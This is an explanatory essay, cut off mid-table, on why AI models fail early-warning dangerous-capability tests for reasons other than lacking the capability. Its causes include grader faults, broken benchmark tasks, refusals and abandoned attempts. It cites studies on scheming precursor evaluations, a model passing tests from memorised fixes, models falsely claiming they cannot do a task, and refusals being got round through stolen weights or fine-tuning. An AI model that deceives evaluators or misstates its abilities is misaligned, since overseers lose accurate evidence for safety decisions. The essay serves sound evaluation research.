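# When AI models fail early-warning tests for reasons other than missing capability

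## What a failed early-warning task shows

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful, such as breaking into the control network of a power grid or developing a biological weapon. AI companies run these evaluations during development and before release, and government institutes and independent organisations run them too. Many of the tests are deliberately easier than the harmful activity. Evaluators expect a model to pass these easier tests some time before it can carry out the harmful activity, which gives the developer a warning and time to prepare safeguards.

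A precursor task is an easier test that evaluators use to track an ability, called the target capability. A model that fails a precursor task often lacks the target capability, but it can also fail because a grading program rejected the layout of a right answer, or because the test gave it no way to open a file. An incidental hurdle is anything that can make a model fail a task even though it has the target capability. False reassurance is the mistaken conclusion that a model lacks a capability, drawn from a failure that had another cause.

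### From a threat model to a task

Evaluators begin with a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm and by what route. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's staff then identify the main paths by which a model could contribute to severe harm and the minimal set of capabilities it would need for each, which they call a Critical Capability Level. They run "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model has come to that level. They set an alert threshold slightly below it, so that a fast-improving model should trigger an alert before it can reach the critical level between rounds of testing.

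Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through one such chain for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. In their threat model, a technical non-expert uses a model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as someone a tier more skilled. Nobody can ethically run that as an experiment, so they substitute capture-the-flag tasks, which are security exercises where success means finding a hidden string. They consider the substitute adequate only if failing it implies that the threat is of no concern. This condition is demanding because it requires that no model able to help the attacker would fail the tasks.

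*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* offers one reason to infer from a failed early-warning task that a model lacks the more advanced capability being tested for. It defines "precursory capabilities" as components that a more advanced capability requires. For example, a system that cannot reason about the fact that people can affect it cannot reason about a need to undermine their oversight. The argument has two steps. The first infers from the failed task that the model lacks the component. The second infers from the missing component that the model lacks the target capability, which follows if the component really is indispensable.

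Failing an early-warning task is reassuring only if the failure shows that the model lacks the precursor skill, and if that skill arrives before the dangerous capability. Either assumption can be wrong. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) dispute the second in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, arguing that nothing guarantees the precursor arrives first, since one underlying improvement could bring both at the same moment. A back-test provides limited further evidence. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compared 22 models' scores on precursor tasks with their scores on later, direct tests of scheming, in which a model deceives or subverts its developers or users in pursuit of a goal. The precursor scores predicted the later ones poorly to moderately. However, Apollo Research's diagnosis of the hardest precursor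 tasks points to a problem with the first assumption, because these tasks tended to hinge on a single unexpected insight, and even very capable models missed it and scored zero. The suites were small and the direct tests partly measured inclination as well as ability, so the result is a caution about these tasks and may not apply to precursor tasks in general.

Real decisions depend on this argument. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches none of the defined levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. METR (2024), an organisation that tests whether models can act autonomously, published an example protocol that converts task results into a "horizon", roughly the length of task a model can handle, measured in human working time. METR judged that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe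 if deployed, or even if scaled up fourfold. In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Its advisers applied that framework to o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI reported that neither model reached "High", the lower of the framework's two danger levels, in any tracked category.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows what happens without such a finding. The company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the higher level, "Critical", for cyberattacks. Although it had not established that Astra was at that level, it tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. False reassurance matters because it removes the reason to take such precautions.

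### An invented example: the training-bug task

Suppose the threat model is that an AI system speeds up AI research so much that safeguards cannot keep pace. The target capability is doing AI research unaided. Researchers spend much of their time working out why an experiment went wrong, so an evaluator picks that skill as the precursor.

In the task, an engineer was training a small language model when the run crashed halfway, and after the restart the model stopped improving. The agent under test receives a folder with the training code, a settings file and a very long log. One faulty line of code made the program restart from the beginning of its data instead of resuming where it had stopped, so the model kept training on the same early portion of the text. The agent must write the file name and the number of the faulty line into an answer file, which a grading program compares with the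 stored solution.

A language model on its own only produces text. To open the folder, it needs a scaffold, which is the program around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands, returns the results and manages its memory. Elicitation is getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, tools, scaffolding or further training. A transcript is the full record of one attempt, including the instructions, the model's text, its tool calls and what the tools returned.

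If the agent scores zero, its transcript might show that it read the log, noticed the restart, and blamed the wrong part of the program because it misunderstood how the data loading worked. The evaluator meant to test for this kind of failure. Or the transcript might show that the agent found the faulty line but reported it in a sentence instead of as the file name, colon and number that the grading program required.

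OpenAI runs a real test much like this one. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 41 bugs from the company's own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. OpenAI calls debugging a possible "early bellwether" of research ability because it requires searching through large amounts of information but no new infrastructure. Astra scored 78.05%, which would be 32 of the 41, and remained below the company's indicative threshold for High. How reassuring that is depends on why Astra failed the remaining bugs. Sometimes the test itself is the cause. OpenAI dropped an older research test, OPQA, partly because a review found that some of its problems could not be solved under test conditions. Every model fails such a problem, so the failure is not evidence that a model lacks ability.

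### Why success and failure are not symmetrical

If the agent names the right line, the model can find that bug, whatever the evaluator later learns about the scaffold or the prompt. If the agent fails, the evaluator has learned only that this model did not produce the answer in this set-up. The same model might produce it with a better scaffold next month.

According to Barnett and Thiergart, a success establishes a lower bound on what a model can do, but failures, however many, don't show the most it can do. OpenAI appears to accept at least part of this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, quotes the company as regarding any one-time elicitation as a lower bound.

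A success proves that a model can solve a task only if the model didn't find the solution in a file left in the folder or remember it from its training data. METR advises evaluators to collect specific evidence of memorisation before they discount a high score on those grounds. Even a genuine success proves only that the model can do that particular task. A model that finds one bug may still be unable to run a research programme.

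Barnett and Thiergart say that a failure does not, on its own, give strong evidence that the capability is missing. It gives some evidence, and how much depends on how likely a capable model was to fail too.

### How much a failure is worth

Call that likelihood *h*, for hurdle: the probability that a model with the target capability fails the task anyway. Assume that a model without the capability always fails, and that before the test the evaluator thought the two possibilities equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives

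P(capable | failed) = (½ × h) / (½ × h + ½ × 1) = h / (1 + h)

In a hypothetical group of 200 models, 100 are capable and 100 are not. With h = 0.5, 50 of the capable models fail along with all 100 of the others, so one third of the failures come from capable models. The chance that a failing model is capable is 9% with h = 0.1 and 44% with h = 0.8. With h = 1 it is 50%, the same as before the test.

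A failure multiplies the prior odds of capability by h, whatever those odds are. If an evaluator thought a model was 80% likely to be capable, perhaps because it did well on similar tasks, the prior odds were 4 to 1. A failure with h = 0.5 lowers them to 2 to 1, so the model is still 67% likely to be capable. With the same h, an evaluator who started at 10% would end at about 5%.

Running the task again helps only if the hurdles affect each attempt independently, as a tool that crashes at random half the time does. A grading program that rejects the model's habitual way of writing line numbers will block every attempt if it blocks the first. For ten failures in a row, replace h in the formula with the probability that a capable model fails all ten times, which is h¹⁰ with the crashing tool and still h with the grading program.

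| h | After one failure | After ten, hurdles independent | After ten, one hurdle blocks every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | practically 0% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.1% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 10% | 44% |

Most real set-ups presumably fall between the last two columns. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a fixed fault blocks every attempt by a capable model, and that otherwise random mishaps spoil 37.5% of its attempts. A single attempt then has h = 0.5, as before. The chance that the model is capable falls from 33% after one failure to about 17% after ten. A thousand failures would leave it there, because ten are already very unlikely to all be random mishaps, and repetition cannot rule out the fixed fault.

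Error bars can miss this kind of error. Under METR's protocol, evaluators who need to be confident that a model is below a threshold repeat the tasks until the 95% confidence interval lies below it. The interval reflects how much scores vary from run to run. A hurdle unrelated to capability that blocks every run creates no variation, so the interval is narrow but too low. METR also wants a person to read the transcript of every run that fell short of full marks, which is a better way to catch this kind of error than repeating the tasks.

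Several small chances of error can add up to a large h. In the training-bug task, a capable agent has to get through a log too long to display at once, use the correct syntax for its tools, stay within its time limit, decide to finish instead of asking the absent engineer a question, and write the answer in the expected form. If it does each of these five things 90% of the time, and the chances are independent, it succeeds in 0.9⁵ = 59% of attempts. So h is 0.41, and one failure leaves a 29% chance that the model is capable. To bring h down to 0.1, the agent would have to do each of the five about 98% of the time.

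The same arithmetic affects thresholds. An evaluator with a hundred such bugs who sets the alarm at a score of 70% will probably never raise it, since a fully capable model averages 59%. The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends a safety buffer in thresholds partly for this reason, in case a developer is drawing out less than the model can do. But the right buffer size depends on h, which nobody has measured.

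The main disagreement is over whether anyone can measure how well elicitation has worked. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has got the best out of a model. Goemans and colleagues set a lower standard in their template, which requires evaluators to elicit only as well as the attacker in the threat model could. Modest effort may be enough if that attacker is an amateur, while a sophisticated attacker calls for the best known tools, scaffolds and further training. Barnett and Thiergart concede much of this for human misuse, at least in principle, but not for a model acting on its own against its developer's wishes, because it might use abilities that no evaluator managed to draw out.

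For AI research, some evidence comes from outside the tests. Google DeepMind does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does, so it may also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work. If an agent fails the training-bug task but repairs broken runs for the company's engineers every day, the task is probably at fault.

Several kinds of hurdle raise h. Answer formats, graders and test environments can reject or break good work. The model may refuse the task or abandon an attempt, and it may lack tools or have a weak scaffold. It may also get too few attempts, too little further training or too small a token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write before the attempt is stopped). Finally, the task may demand side skills that it isn't meant to measure. An evaluator can repair some of these hurdles in an afternoon,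 and METR sorts failures largely by how easily a fix would carry over to other tasks. Other hurdles are part of the task's design, and anyone repairing the training-bug task would have to remove them before it was run.

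## Answer formats, graders and broken test environments

An agent that finds the faulty line in the training-bug task can still score zero, the same as for a wrong answer, if any step in the grading fails. Its answer must follow a format rule, a program must extract it from the model's text, and it must match the stored solution. If the task asks for working code, the code must also pass tests on a computer set up for them.

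### From the model's text to a score

Most automatically graded tests specify how the model must present its final answer. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), for instance, the model must put this answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box. Some format rules also restrict what else the model can write. CyberSecEval 2, a suite of security tests, called for the answer alone, which left no room for the model to write out its reasoning.

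A parser then extracts the answer. Most parsers use regular expressions, patterns that match strings of characters. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes one for multiple-choice questions. It tries five patterns in order, such as the words "correct answer" followed by a letter, or a letter and a full stop at the start of a line. If none matches, it takes the last letter that follows the word "answer" or "correct". The response "Of the four, only b meets both conditions" would match nothing. The researchers therefore also send every response to a small language model and prefer its answer to the one the patterns give.

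Without such a backup, many responses can be lost. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists how often patterns found no answer. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the rate was 0.1% on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, and 25.2% on GPQA, a graduate-level set. For the smallest EuroLLM model, it was 97.6% on the same part of ARC, so that model's score would hardly measure its knowledge of science. Not all of the lost responses were correct, since a weak model may ramble through a hard question and never choose an option.

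A parser can also extract the wrong answer. According to *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), a widely available parser for multilingual arithmetic problems treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. A German answer of "1.000", meaning one thousand, would become 1. Such errors don't affect all models equally, because models format their answers differently. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Gemma-3-27B scored higher than Qwen-3-32B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when answers were graded by pattern matching, but lower when humans graded them.

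The grader then compares the answer with an answer key, which may be incomplete. While building *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), researchers noticed that many models gave the same "wrong" answers to some questions. These answers were valid synonyms missing from the key.

Evaluators disagree about what to do when they can't extract an answer from a response. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts the response as wrong, because following the format partly depends on ability. For multiple-choice questions, *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* uses a language model to work out which letter the response indicates, and excludes the question from the score if that fails too. *EuroLLM-22B* argues that minor formatting differences should matter only in tests of formatting.

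For a precursor task, the threat model should determine how strictly the answer format is graded. A person planning an attack can understand "line 214 of the loader" as easily as "loader.py:214", so rejecting the longer version does not help measure the danger. An agent whose output goes straight into other software does need the exact form, but it would often see an error message and could try again, which a one-shot test does not allow.

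### A stray "I" and a 48-point gap

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds change how safely models behave. The study ran six models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions and the handling of harmful or harmless requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. One let the model use simple tools, another added a critic, and the third, "map-reduce", split each question into sub-questions for separate calls to the model and combined the results. Across 60,112 scored responses, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with about 75% of answers with the tools or the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce.

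Part of the map-reduce loss came from the format. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, but the calls that handled the sub-questions almost never received the answer options. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions, four of five models regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth regained nothing. Gringras also added an instruction to consider the options, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much of the gain was due to format.

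The scoring program misread some answers in a small side test of three ready-made agent frameworks, with about 50 questions per set-up. The questions were about AI systems and had two options, A and B. When the program found no clear answer, it took the first capital letter standing alone. If a response began "I can determine that...", the program recorded the pronoun "I" as the chosen option, so the response could not be scored as correct.

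The CrewAI framework tended to produce one-letter answers, which the program scored correctly, while OpenAI's Agents SDK produced responses averaging 765 characters. Their scores appeared to differ by 48 percentage points. When Gringras restricted the program's matching pattern to the letters A to E, the gap shrank to 15 points, and formatting still explained the remainder. Gringras estimates that the original pattern alone caused errors of 32 to 41 points, enough to distort the ranking of the frameworks.

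Gringras found the fault by reading raw responses next to their scores. A statistical check that repeated the analysis under hundreds of combinations of analytic choices had not revealed it. The fault did not affect the main study because that study's parser accepted only letters that were options for the question being scored. Gringras had written the side test's scorer later and more hurriedly.

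Reading the raw text exposed another fault in the same side test. The program that loaded the bias questions had left out the answer options, so no model in any framework could choose "unknown". The complete absence of "unknown" answers looked like evidence that agent frameworks make models far more biased. Both false findings had plausible explanations, and Gringras thinks they would have convinced anyone who did not look at the prompts and responses.

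Gringras studied tests of safe behaviour, not of dangerous capabilities. But the same scoring program could have marked questions about virology, and an evaluator who expected a low score on those would have had little reason to look for a stray pronoun.

One easy precaution is to report scores twice, once with unreadable answers counted as failures and once with them left out. For Gemini 3 Pro, the tool-using scaffold lowered the share of safe answers by 1.6 percentage points when unreadable answers counted as failures, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were left out.

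### SWE-bench and its hidden tests

When the answer is a program, the grader usually runs tests on it, as in SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023. Each task is based on a reported problem that a human programmer has already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must edit the code without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is solved, while others check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The edited code must pass all the tests.

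According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), SWE-bench was one of several evaluations the company used to track the Medium risk level for model autonomy in its Preparedness Framework. A key component of that level was the ability to complete software-engineering tasks unaided. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark systematically underestimated what models could do.

In one task, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. After some discussion, the project's programmers decided to phase the setting out, and their test checked for a deprecation warning with exact wording. The report given to the agent didn't mention a warning. An agent could therefore fail the test by making the setting work, which seemed to be what the user wanted.

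OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three developers on each. They flagged 38.3% for vague problem descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI filtered out 68.3% of the tasks. It said this filter was probably too strict, because one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task. It built SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, from the remainder.

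GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, scored 16% on the original benchmark with the best available scaffold and 33.2% on the cleaned set. The cleaned set also had fewer long tasks, which could have raised the score on its own, so OpenAI compared results within each difficulty band. Averaged over scaffolds, scores rose within the bands too, most clearly in the two easiest, which had the most tasks. This supports OpenAI's view that much of the gain came from removing impossible tasks.

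Sound tasks made up 31.7% of the original. If GPT-4o solved a third of them, they contributed between 10 and 11 points to its score of 16. The other 5 or 6 points must have come from the flagged tasks, so it solved about 8% of those. If the flagged tasks were otherwise no harder, a model able to solve one would have failed it about three times in four, which puts the hurdle, h in the earlier formula, at roughly 0.75. This estimate could be well off, because the 500 tasks were not a random sample of the sound ones.

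Cleaning the benchmark did not remove all of its faulty problems. By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tests were responsible for the remaining failures (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. At least 59.4% of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, or descriptions that left out something the tests required.

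Most of these tests were too narrow. In a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. A working solution that uses another name crashes before the tests can check it. Other tests were too broad. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault in a function, but its tests come from a fix that addressed three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

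OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect, and human engineers and AI agents supervised by a researcher then reviewed them separately. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers' review found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

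| Benchmark and date of review | Tasks reviewed | How OpenAI selected them | Share judged faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, August 2024 | 1,699 | At random | 68.3%, probably too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | 138 of 500 | o3 did not solve them consistently | At least 59.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, July 2026 | All 731 public tasks | Automated filter, then close review of 286 | 27.4% (agents), 34.1% (engineers) |

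The percentages have different bases. The 59.4% is a share of the problems that a strong model had trouble with, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. If no model could legitimately pass those 82, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best reported score was already within three points of that.

Sometimes a test fails because of the computer running it. OpenAI found that SWE-bench's software environments were hard to set up reliably, so tests could fail regardless of what the agent had written. In a later audit, it mentioned differences in operating system or Python version as causes. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators responded with a new evaluation program that runs each task in a container, a sealed package with its own software. Even so, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on only 484 of the 500 tasks, those the research group has validated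 on its own machines.

Other agent benchmarks have had similar problems. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, that ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location. Some exercises in InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, were impossible to solve.

### Why hard tasks hide these faults

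An evaluator will suspect the test if a model that writes working software fails to add two numbers, but will record a failure and move on if the same model misses a bug that took an experienced researcher two days to find. Failure on a hard task is unsurprising, so evaluators rarely investigate it. Precursor tasks near an alarm threshold are hard on purpose, so failures on them are among the least likely to be checked.

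Faulty tasks also make up a growing share of failures as models improve, and the failures of strong models matter most for safety decisions. If 10 tasks in a 100-task benchmark are broken and impossible to pass, a weak model that solves 20% of the sound tasks has 82 failures, 12% of them due to broken tasks. A strong model that solves 90% of the sound tasks has only 19 failures, but more than half are due to broken tasks. This may be why the audit of SWE-bench Verified found so many faults among the problems that o3 missed, even though three developers had approved each one in 2024.

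Gaps in an answer key are also harder to notice on hard questions. The missing synonyms in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* were found because many models agreed on them. When only one model can answer a question, a correct answer missing from the key looks like a mistake. Parsing can fail more often on harder questions too. For nearly every model that *BERT-as-a-Judge* lists, the parsing patterns failed more often on GPQA than on the school-level questions.

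Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, such as 100, the task is usually broken. This advice is for developers who test agents on work that should be feasible. Dangerous-capability tests should include some tasks that no current model can do, so failure on every attempt is harder to interpret there. It is still a good reason to check the task, for example by confirming that a known correct solution passes the grader.

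### Whether grading faults lower or raise scores

Grading faults can also make a model look better than it is. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), human checks showed that an automated judge gave too much credit on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers replaced it with exact matching. Showing the answer options can also raise scores. On 50 MMLU questions, five models in Gringras's study scored 85.4% with the options shown and 76.2% when they answered freely. The two formats had different graders, and a few questions made little sense without their options, so the options may help less than the gap suggests.

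A benchmark can overstate some scores and understate others. CORE-Bench Hard asks agents to reproduce published scientific results from the original code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports that agents could take shortcuts on it, which makes a high score weaker evidence of capability. Grading errors also lowered the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 until manual scoring corrected them, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page.

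Memorisation is the largest documented source of score inflation in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6 points on the 500-task benchmark. In one Django task, the tests required a setting named `edit_only`, which the problem description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that the setting might have been added around Django 4.1, which it had evidently learned from the release notes. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks.

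The evidence suggests that faults in the tasks themselves tend to make scores too low. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI's agents judged that the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks was tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers put the figure at 9.4%. These tasks made up 15% and 28%, respectively, of those each group called broken. Most of the other broken tasks had overly strict tests or poor instructions, which penalise good work. The doubling of GPT-4o's score in 2024 also supports this conclusion.

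There are two reasons to discount this evidence somewhat. First, the February 2026 audit examined only problems that o3 had trouble with, so it was unlikely to find many undeserved passes. The SWE-bench Pro review drew partly on records of failed attempts, which may have made it less likely to find them too. Second, models pass many of the broken tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro reached 80.3%, although only about 70% of the tasks are sound. Even if that model solved every sound task, it must have passed about a third of the broken ones, through weak tests, memorised fixes or good guesses about what the tests required.

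A strong model's score on an old public benchmark could, on balance, overstate or understate its capability. A model is much less likely to have memorised answers to a new precursor task that its developers have kept private, and grading faults on such a task are more likely to make the score too low than too high.

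## Refusals and abandoned attempts

A model can also score zero because it did no work or stopped early. In the training-bug task, the agent might refuse to touch a company's private code, or claim that it can't read files when it has a tool for that. The provider's filter might cut off its reply. Or the agent might read half the log and then ask the absent engineer what to do next. Each of these causes needs a different fix, even though the score is the same.

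### How an attempt ends without an answer

In an outright refusal, the model itself declines, usually because its developer trained it to turn down certain requests. A usage filter is separate software that the provider runs around the model. In its April 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, recorded each blocked attempt as either "model refusal" or "content filter". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes filters that monitor a model as it writes and can stop an answer partway. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for the largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones, and that they can get in the way of harmless users. Such a filter is likely to block an evaluator's hacking exercise because the exercise resembles an attack.

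Some filters hand the request to a weaker model. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a very broad range of biology questions put to Fable 5 went to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic describes a similar fallback for some work on developing frontier language models. A tester who didn't check which model had responded could record Opus's score as Fable's.

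A model may also claim that it can't do something it can do. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, gave six models 500 easy questions that need no outside information, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2% correctly without tools, but only 63.5% when they had a related but unnecessary tool, such as a lookup for astronomical data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly named the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

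This experiment comes close to measuring h, the probability that a capable model fails, because the researchers knew which questions each model could answer. With the tool available, the six models together failed 1,056 of the 2,945 questions they had answered correctly without it, so h was 0.36. It was 0.76 for Flash-Lite and zero for Grok 4.1 Fast. False claims of inability don't explain the whole loss. Llama 3.3 70B called the useless tool in 76% of trials, which probably caused some of its failures. But Flash-Lite called its tool in only 7.8% of trials, and adding one sentence of instructions raised its score from 23.4% to 64.4%. The questions were harmless and most of the models were small or old, so these numbers don't apply to tests of dangerous capabilities, although those tests also routinely give models tools.

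Finally, a model may start work and then give up. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) calls this an "eventual soft refusal". The model stops using its tools and instead declares the task impossible, asks for help or tells the user what to do. Unlike the other three, this behaviour often follows a real attempt, which makes it harder to interpret.

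### The UK AI Security Institute's 6,390 transcripts

The institute, a government body, ran nine models on 71 private capture-the-flag tasks ranging from novice to expert level. Each model attempted each task ten times, which produced 6,390 transcripts. The models came from two unnamed developers, A and B, who released them between February 2024 and May 2025. The institute numbered them from oldest to newest, so B5 is developer B's newest.

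Each agent worked on an isolated Linux machine with five tools: one to run Python, one to run system commands, two to take apart compiled programs, and one to submit a proposed flag. Agents could submit any number of flags. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. If a model replied without calling a tool, the scaffold sent a message telling it to continue.

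Newer models had higher pass rates. The newest from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024. The researchers then read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks and found refusals, policy warnings and agents that had stopped trying, none of which was apparent from the pass rates. They used simple counts to find out how common these were.

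Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and the shorter ones tended to be successes, since finding the flag ended the attempt. The worst case was the roughly 30% of B4's transcripts that had around 800 messages. In these, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which B4 typically entered into the tool for submitting flags. The scaffold treated each refusal as a wrong flag and prompted the model again, which led to another refusal.

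The number of calls to each tool pointed to the same fault. B4 called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. The UK AI Security Institute also measured how many of each model's messages contained a tool call, as a sign of whether the model was working as instructed. That measure alone would not have revealed the fault. B4 did well on it, presumably because an apology sent through the submission tool still counts as a tool call.

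How much refusals lowered B4's score depends on how they were spread across tasks. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If B4 had refused a random 30% of attempts, the chance of it refusing all ten at a given task would be about six in a million, and its score would have barely changed. If it had instead refused every attempt at the same 30% of tasks, it would have failed about 21 of the 71 tasks for that reason alone. The second case seems closer to what happened. The researchers plotted one failed attempt by each model at each of ten tasks that no model solved, and on seven of those tasks B4 ran almost no Python or system commands. These ten tasks may be unrepresentative, but the institute concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 was able to solve the tasks it hadn't attempted.

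In a search for set phrases, the developer's usage-policy warning appeared in 31% of B5's transcripts and a stock refusal in 10%. B5 still solved 55% of the tasks, which is best read as a minimum because the warnings and refusals may have lowered its score.

Other models gave up. B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter summary of the study, adds that the rate was below 50% for two models. The researchers also had the language model GPT-4.1 check the messages from failed attempts at the ten unsolved tasks. It found that in 20% to 60% of their messages, B1, B2 and B3 said the task was impossible as described, asked for more information or gave the user instructions. A1 wrote long letters of resignation. In one, which opened with "My dearest friend", it blamed a lack of access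 to the program files. A1, B2 and B3 wrote long messages more often as an attempt went on, and tended to do so where they had stopped calling tools.

It is less clear that these models could have done better. An agent that has run out of ideas has a reason to stop, and no model had solved any of the tasks in this check. The two newest models almost never gave up and also solved the most tasks overall. Persistence may have raised their scores, or they may have been capable enough to still have something to try, and the transcripts are consistent with both explanations.

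The researchers did not rerun the tasks with the problems fixed, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data which failures would have disappeared with different prompts, another scaffold or a version of the model that didn't refuse. They think B4 might have scored much higher, but they have no corrected figure. They checked message content in only part of the transcripts, so their estimates of how often models gave up are rougher than the counts for B4.

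They recommend that evaluators publish the results of such checks with the scores. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes newer software for reading large numbers of transcripts.

### When a refusal is reassuring

Whether a refusal reduces risk depends on which attackers the threat model includes. Someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without the provider's filter and train it further until it no longer refuses. An insider at the company may have access to a version that never refused. Outsiders can also get around refusals without stealing anything if the developer publishes the weights, or lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) without checking what the result will do. In all these cases, a refusal during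 testing is almost no evidence of what an attacker could get from the model.

Refusals are also weak evidence about what a model will do on its own, because they show how it responds to requests. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes harmful cyber actions that the model might start without a user asking for them.

A refusal can reasonably count as a safeguard when the attacker is an outsider who can reach the model only through the developer's product, and when the refusal holds up against repeated attempts. Capability tests don't check the second condition, because they use plain questions with no attempt to persuade the model. Developers and outside groups therefore test refusals separately. In its account of the path to Astra's release, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.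 SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on prompts that a model should decline. The results spanned more than 90 percentage points, so one model's reliable refusals don't show that another model will refuse reliably.

Even then, a refusal belongs in the assessment of safeguards and should not lower the capability score. Under OpenAI's framework, a finding of High or Critical capability triggers the requirement for stronger safeguards. If refusals kept a model's score below the threshold, the developer would conclude that the model did not need those safeguards, even though an existing safeguard had produced the low score. The developer might then relax the refusals in a later release, or sell access to a less restricted version, without having measured what the model can do.

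Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports refusal and capability separately. The fully trained model refused when tested on running an influence campaign. Anthropic also tested a version that didn't refuse, and found it well below the capability needed to run such a campaign autonomously. The capability result would still be relevant if someone stole the weights.

### Testing without refusals or filters

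Anthropic used a helpful-only model, which a developer trains to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. Developers normally keep these models inside the company, so outside evaluators can use one only if the developer grants access. Filters are separate from the model, so the developer can switch them off for a tester without changing it.

SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 shows why switching off the filter may not be enough. OpenAI disabled its biological content filter for the test, and SecureBio recorded no filter blocks on one set of agent tasks, but the model itself still refused. On another set, in which agents use specialised biology software, it refused so often on most tasks that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions from the few remaining attempts. When it tested Astra five months later, SecureBio also received helpful-only versions. One reproduced biological AI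 models from published papers to 83% of their reported performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks.

OpenAI ran its own tests for the Critical level in biology on both kinds of model and reports the better result. In these tests, the models make predictions from unpublished laboratory data.

| Test of biological prediction | Astra | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
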